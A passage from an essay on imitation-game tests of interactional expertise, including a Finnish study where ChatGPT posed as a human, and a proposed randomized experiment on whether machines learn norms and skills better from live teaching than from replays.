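Researchers score the game with an identification ratio. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, give the formula, following a 2014 paper by Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans:

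IR = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + undecided).

If judges are right 50 times, wrong 30 times and undecided 20 times, the ratio is (50 − 30)/100, or 0.2. A ratio of 1 means that they always identified the real member, and 0 means that they did no better than chance. A ratio below 0 means that the pretender seemed more authentic than the real member. Different results can give the same ratio, since judges who were right 20 times, undecided 80 times and never wrong would also score 0.2. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had to choose, so their results convert directly to ratios of about 0.53 against ELIZA and −0.46 against GPT-4.5 with its persona.

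Collins and his colleagues began with colour-blind people in 2004. They wanted to demonstrate the "strong interactional hypothesis", he explained in remarks quoted by Anecdote. This holds that someone who has only talked with a group's members can, in principle, become as fluent as those who do the work, so that no test using language alone could tell them apart. Colour-blind people suited the experiment because they grow up hearing talk about colours they cannot fully distinguish. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports that judges could not distinguish people who were well socialised in a group's language from those who also had the practical experience, but could distinguish people who were not well socialised.

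In 2005 Collins, a sociologist, played the game himself, pretending to be a gravitational wave physicist. He passed, and *Nature* reported it the following year under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges".

Collins and Evans (2015) recall in *Expertise Revisited I* that they did not really believe their hypothesis when they began testing blind people in 2007. They wanted to find where it failed and were surprised when they didn't. They have since concluded that it needs modifying, because some conditions present from birth affect early brain development.

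They also explain why the hypothesis is so hard to prove. A person may fail because they had too little chance to learn the language, or pass because they learned from more than talk. Most colour-blind people, for example, see some colours and have matched clothes and picked ripe fruit, as well as hearing others discuss colour. Collins's own pass is informative mainly because we know he had spent years among the physicists without doing their work, although he could also read their papers.

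### What a machine's pass would show

Segersven and Henttonen tested a machine in the role of the pretender. In May 2026, 36 people in Finland each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish, and said which was human. The researchers expected the model to fail because Finnish makes up a small share of the text available for training, and people speak it quite differently from how they write it formally. In earlier games, even the children of Somali immigrants who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

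The judges' final decisions were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, so right minus wrong decisions, divided by the total, gave a ratio of 0.03. The model passed because this result did not differ significantly from chance, the standard the researchers had set in advance.

That standard is lenient when there are only 36 games. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, calculated from the published spread of the results, runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If no judge were undecided, a ratio of 0.36 would mean judges were right 68% of the time. The test therefore can't rule out that Finnish judges have a useful ability to recognise the model, and almost any machine would pass if the study were small enough.

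The judges' reasons are more revealing than the score. In 23 judgements, they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right twice and wrong 15 times. Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier games between people, because outsiders didn't sound local. But the model had been prepared to sound local. Segersven and Henttonen had used a language model to write the role instructions, which called for everyday expressions and incomplete sentences.

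When a human pretender passes, we can reasonably infer that they have spent time with the group, since there is hardly any other way to become that fluent. We can't infer this about a machine that may have read millions of conversations. If ChatGPT can pass where people who grew up in Finland struggle, its success can't measure how much it has taken part in Finnish life. The games had different judges and pretenders, so they don't show that ChatGPT is better at being Finnish than those people are.

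Collins has argued that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test unless someone embedded it in social life. He could say, with some support, that these tests were not well designed. In a Turing test that Segersven and Ilkka Arminen conducted among rock climbers, the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Specialists may therefore detect a machine that would pass as an ordinary adult. But even if a machine passed among climbers, the result would not show whether it had learned from climbers or from a better collection of their writing. Segersven and Henttonen treat the test as a measure of how credibly a system can present itself as a member of a group. They argue that the result also depends on the prompt, the members' shared knowledge and what the judges believe AI can do.

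### Tests of learning and conduct

Researchers have tested social conduct and learning from feedback more directly. A useful test of whether a machine has learned from people needs a lesson the machine could not already have read and a person to teach it. Few of the experiments in earlier sections have both.

| Test | Could the lesson be in the training data? | Who teaches? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging 555 everyday situations (Strimling and colleagues) | Very likely | Nobody |
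| Copying a route (Bhoopchand and colleagues) | No, because the order changed every time | A bot or a human player who need not respond |
| BabyLM's interaction track | Much of it, but researchers can inspect the small collection of text | A language model |
| Nightly lessons in shopping (Kongsilp) | Partly, because the exam tasks were new but shopping is familiar | Simulated users |
| Coaching in simulated kitchens (Tao and colleagues) | Yes, because many texts give the order of household tasks | An AI model |
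| Practice with corrections (Luo and colleagues) | Hardly, because the robot had to learn the movements on its own equipment | A human operator |
| Correcting a simulated robot in words (*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing*) | Unlikely for one user's preferences | People |

Luo's operators and the people who corrected the simulated robot come closest to providing such a test. But Luo's comparison robots also received corrections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exchange. The study with spoken preferences suggests that a machine can learn from a replay, but its physical arm also had experts' demonstrations to learn from.

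Lessons that already appear in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, are hard to detect. Testing the model before teaching it and using only lessons it fails can miss them, because a model can have an ability that stays hidden until something in the conversation prompts it, as with GPT-4.5's persona. If a teacher's remark had supplied the prompt in that case, an inspector comparing scores from before and after the teaching might have credited the teacher with the whole improvement.

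Once researchers describe a test online, later models may train on the description, as Collins and Thorne expected with their question about goats. Keeping the test secret helps, but researchers still have to be sure that nothing similar was ever written. Choosing the lesson at random after the model's training has finished is safer.

### A norm and a skill chosen by lot

Suppose that groups of five people build models from coloured tiles at a shared bench, and earn money for each model they finish. Every group has a rule about empty trays, which experimenters select with four coin tosses:

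- The tray must go either upside down or on the edge of the bench.
- The duty falls either on the person who took the last tile or on the person to their left.
- The rule lapses either when the person who filled the tray is present or when that person is away.
- Newcomers either have to follow it on their first day or do not.

The tosses give 16 equally likely rules, so even a machine that had read every book on etiquette would have only a one in 16 chance of guessing the whole rule. If learners from different groups end up following their own group's version, the lesson must be the cause.

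Each group would work together for several sessions before a learner arrived, so that the experimenter's rule could become a social norm. Members would have a reason to break the rule, because moving a tray takes time that a builder could spend earning money. Experimenters would ask each member privately what the others do and what they expect, and keep only the groups whose members had come to rely on the rule and minded when others broke it.

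The skill could be pouring 200 grams of sand from a jug with plates fixed inside it. The experimenters would position the plates at random, so the right tilt and speed would differ from jug to jug and change as the jug emptied. A person would practise with one jug for several days and then teach a robot to use it. The experimenters would score the result by weighing the sand, so the score wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion.

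### Live lessons and replays

The experimenters would then assign learners at random to four conditions.

- **Live exchange.** A person works with the learner and reacts to what it does.
- **Replay.** The learner receives everything that one of the live learners saw and heard, at the same pace, including the corrections.
- **Written description.** The learner reads an account that an experienced person wrote after being given as much time as a lesson takes.
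- **Nothing.** The learner receives only the instructions for building or pouring.

Every learner should also make the same number of practice attempts. Otherwise the live learners might do better just because they had practiced while the replay learners only watched. With practice held equal, the main remaining difference is whether anyone responded to the learner's own attempts. But the learner who made a mistake would still learn more from the correction than anyone else would, as with the chef's "gentler".

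The experimenters would have to decide in advance how the machine stores what it learns, and use the same method in all four conditions. If the live learner's weights changed while the replay learner only kept notes, a difference between them could be due to the storage method rather than the live interaction.

Researchers could also vary which senses the learners have. Half of the systems learning a norm might receive only a text transcript, while the other half also receive pictures and sound, including tone of voice. Similarly, only half of the robots learning to pour might have force sensors. Each learner should have the same senses in the test as in the lesson, or it might fail only because its input had become unfamiliar.

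### What to measure

The main test would use new cases. The experimenters might show the learner a tray that two people had filled, only one of whom was present, or a jug with a different amount of sand in it. Where the rule leaves a case open, the experimenters would have to ask each member of the group separately what they expect, and drop the case if the members disagreed.

The experimenters would repeat the test after a week, with the conversation closed but whatever storage they had chosen still available. At least one test should involve no reminder. Asking "What should you do with the tray?" would hint that there is a rule, so it is better to give the machine a busy building task and see whether it deals with the tray unprompted.

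Experimenters can have someone else break the rule to test whether the machine has learned it as a standard, which the machine's own obedience cannot show. An actor might leave an empty tray where it was while the machine watched. A machine that had only memorised a movement would carry on, while one that had learned the standard might mention the tray or put it right. The experimenters would also need to stage correct behaviour, to catch a machine that objects to everything. To test the skill, they could show the machine someone else's pouring and ask it to spot the error before the scales show the result.

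Finally, the machine would take tests of its earlier abilities before and after the lesson. If a robot learns to pour sand but forgets how to pour water, its score on the new task overstates its overall gain. The people scoring all these tests should not know which condition each learner was in.

### How many learners it would take

Suppose that 75% of live learners handle a new case correctly, compared with 60% of replay learners. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. For a two-sided test, these choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 from the normal distribution. The number of learners needed in each condition is about

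n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.75 − 0.60)²
= 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225 ≈ 149.

About 150 independent trials per condition would therefore be enough. With 36, the size of the Finnish study, the experiment would miss the difference about seven times in ten.

The trials have to be independent, so each needs a fresh copy of the machine and its own lesson. Asking one learner 150 questions would not give 150 independent trials. Lessons from the same teacher also tend to be similar. If ten teachers each taught 15 learners, and results from the same teacher had a correlation of 0.05, the number of trials required would rise by a factor of 1 + 14 × 0.05, or 1.7, from 150 to about 255. At half an hour each, the live lessons would still take only about 130 hours.

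Varying the senses increases the number of learners needed. Two levels of sensing and four conditions make eight combinations, or 1,200 learners at 150 each. Testing whether sound helps live learners more than replay learners requires comparing two differences, so detecting an effect of the same size takes roughly twice as many learners in each combination. With so many measures, at least one is likely to look significant by chance, so the researchers should name one main result beforehand. The score on new cases after a week would be a sensible choice.

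### How to read the results

| Result on new cases | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Live beats replay, and replay beats nothing | The recorded lesson helps, and a response to the learner's own attempts adds to it |
| Live and replay are about equal, and both beat the description | The learner needs examples that the writer left out, but can get them from someone else's lesson |
| Live, replay and description are about equal, and all beat nothing | Reading is enough once somebody has written the lesson down |
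| Live is no better than nothing | The machine could not use this teaching, or the teaching was poor |
| Learners given nothing do better than chance on the norm | They could guess part of the rule, so the test needs a new one |

A finding that two conditions are "about equal" needs careful interpretation, because with 150 learners in each condition, a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a true difference of about ten points either way. Narrowing that range to five points either way would take about 650 learners per condition.

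Results may well differ between the norm and the skill. Learners who receive no lesson should still get better at pouring sand if they can see the scales, because they can then notice their own mistakes. They have no comparable way to discover the norm about the trays. If live teaching helped only with the norm, that would support the idea that people matter most where people set the standard. If it helped equally with both, a better explanation would be that live teachers fit their advice to the learner's mistakes.

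The timing of the test also matters, because live learners might do better than the others on the day of the lesson but no better a week later. The exchange would then have helped them perform without having a lasting effect. If they followed the rule but ignored other people's breaches, they would have learned to comply with it, and perhaps to apply it, without treating it as a standard.

Testing people under the same four conditions would be a useful comparison. If they also learned as much from a replay as from a live lesson, the machine's result would reflect the lesson rather than something specific to machines. If people gained from live exchange and the machine did not, Collins would have better evidence of a difference between them than a wrong answer about goats.

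### What the experiment would leave open

A pretrained model would start this experiment knowing a language and probably able to recognise a complaint. The experiment could show that it learned one rule from people, but not whether it could have become able to learn the rule without human text. It also wouldn't test Collins's claim about early family life. A rule about trays takes half an hour to teach and has little to do with a person's idea of honesty, which develops over years. To test whether that kind of upbringing matters, researchers would have to raise machines in different ways from the start and decide what counts as a family for a machine.

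The tile builders would also know they were in an experiment. They might patiently correct a machine for half an hour because they were being paid to, but might not bother in an ordinary workplace. A good result would show that the machine can learn when people are willing to teach it, but not how often people would be willing.
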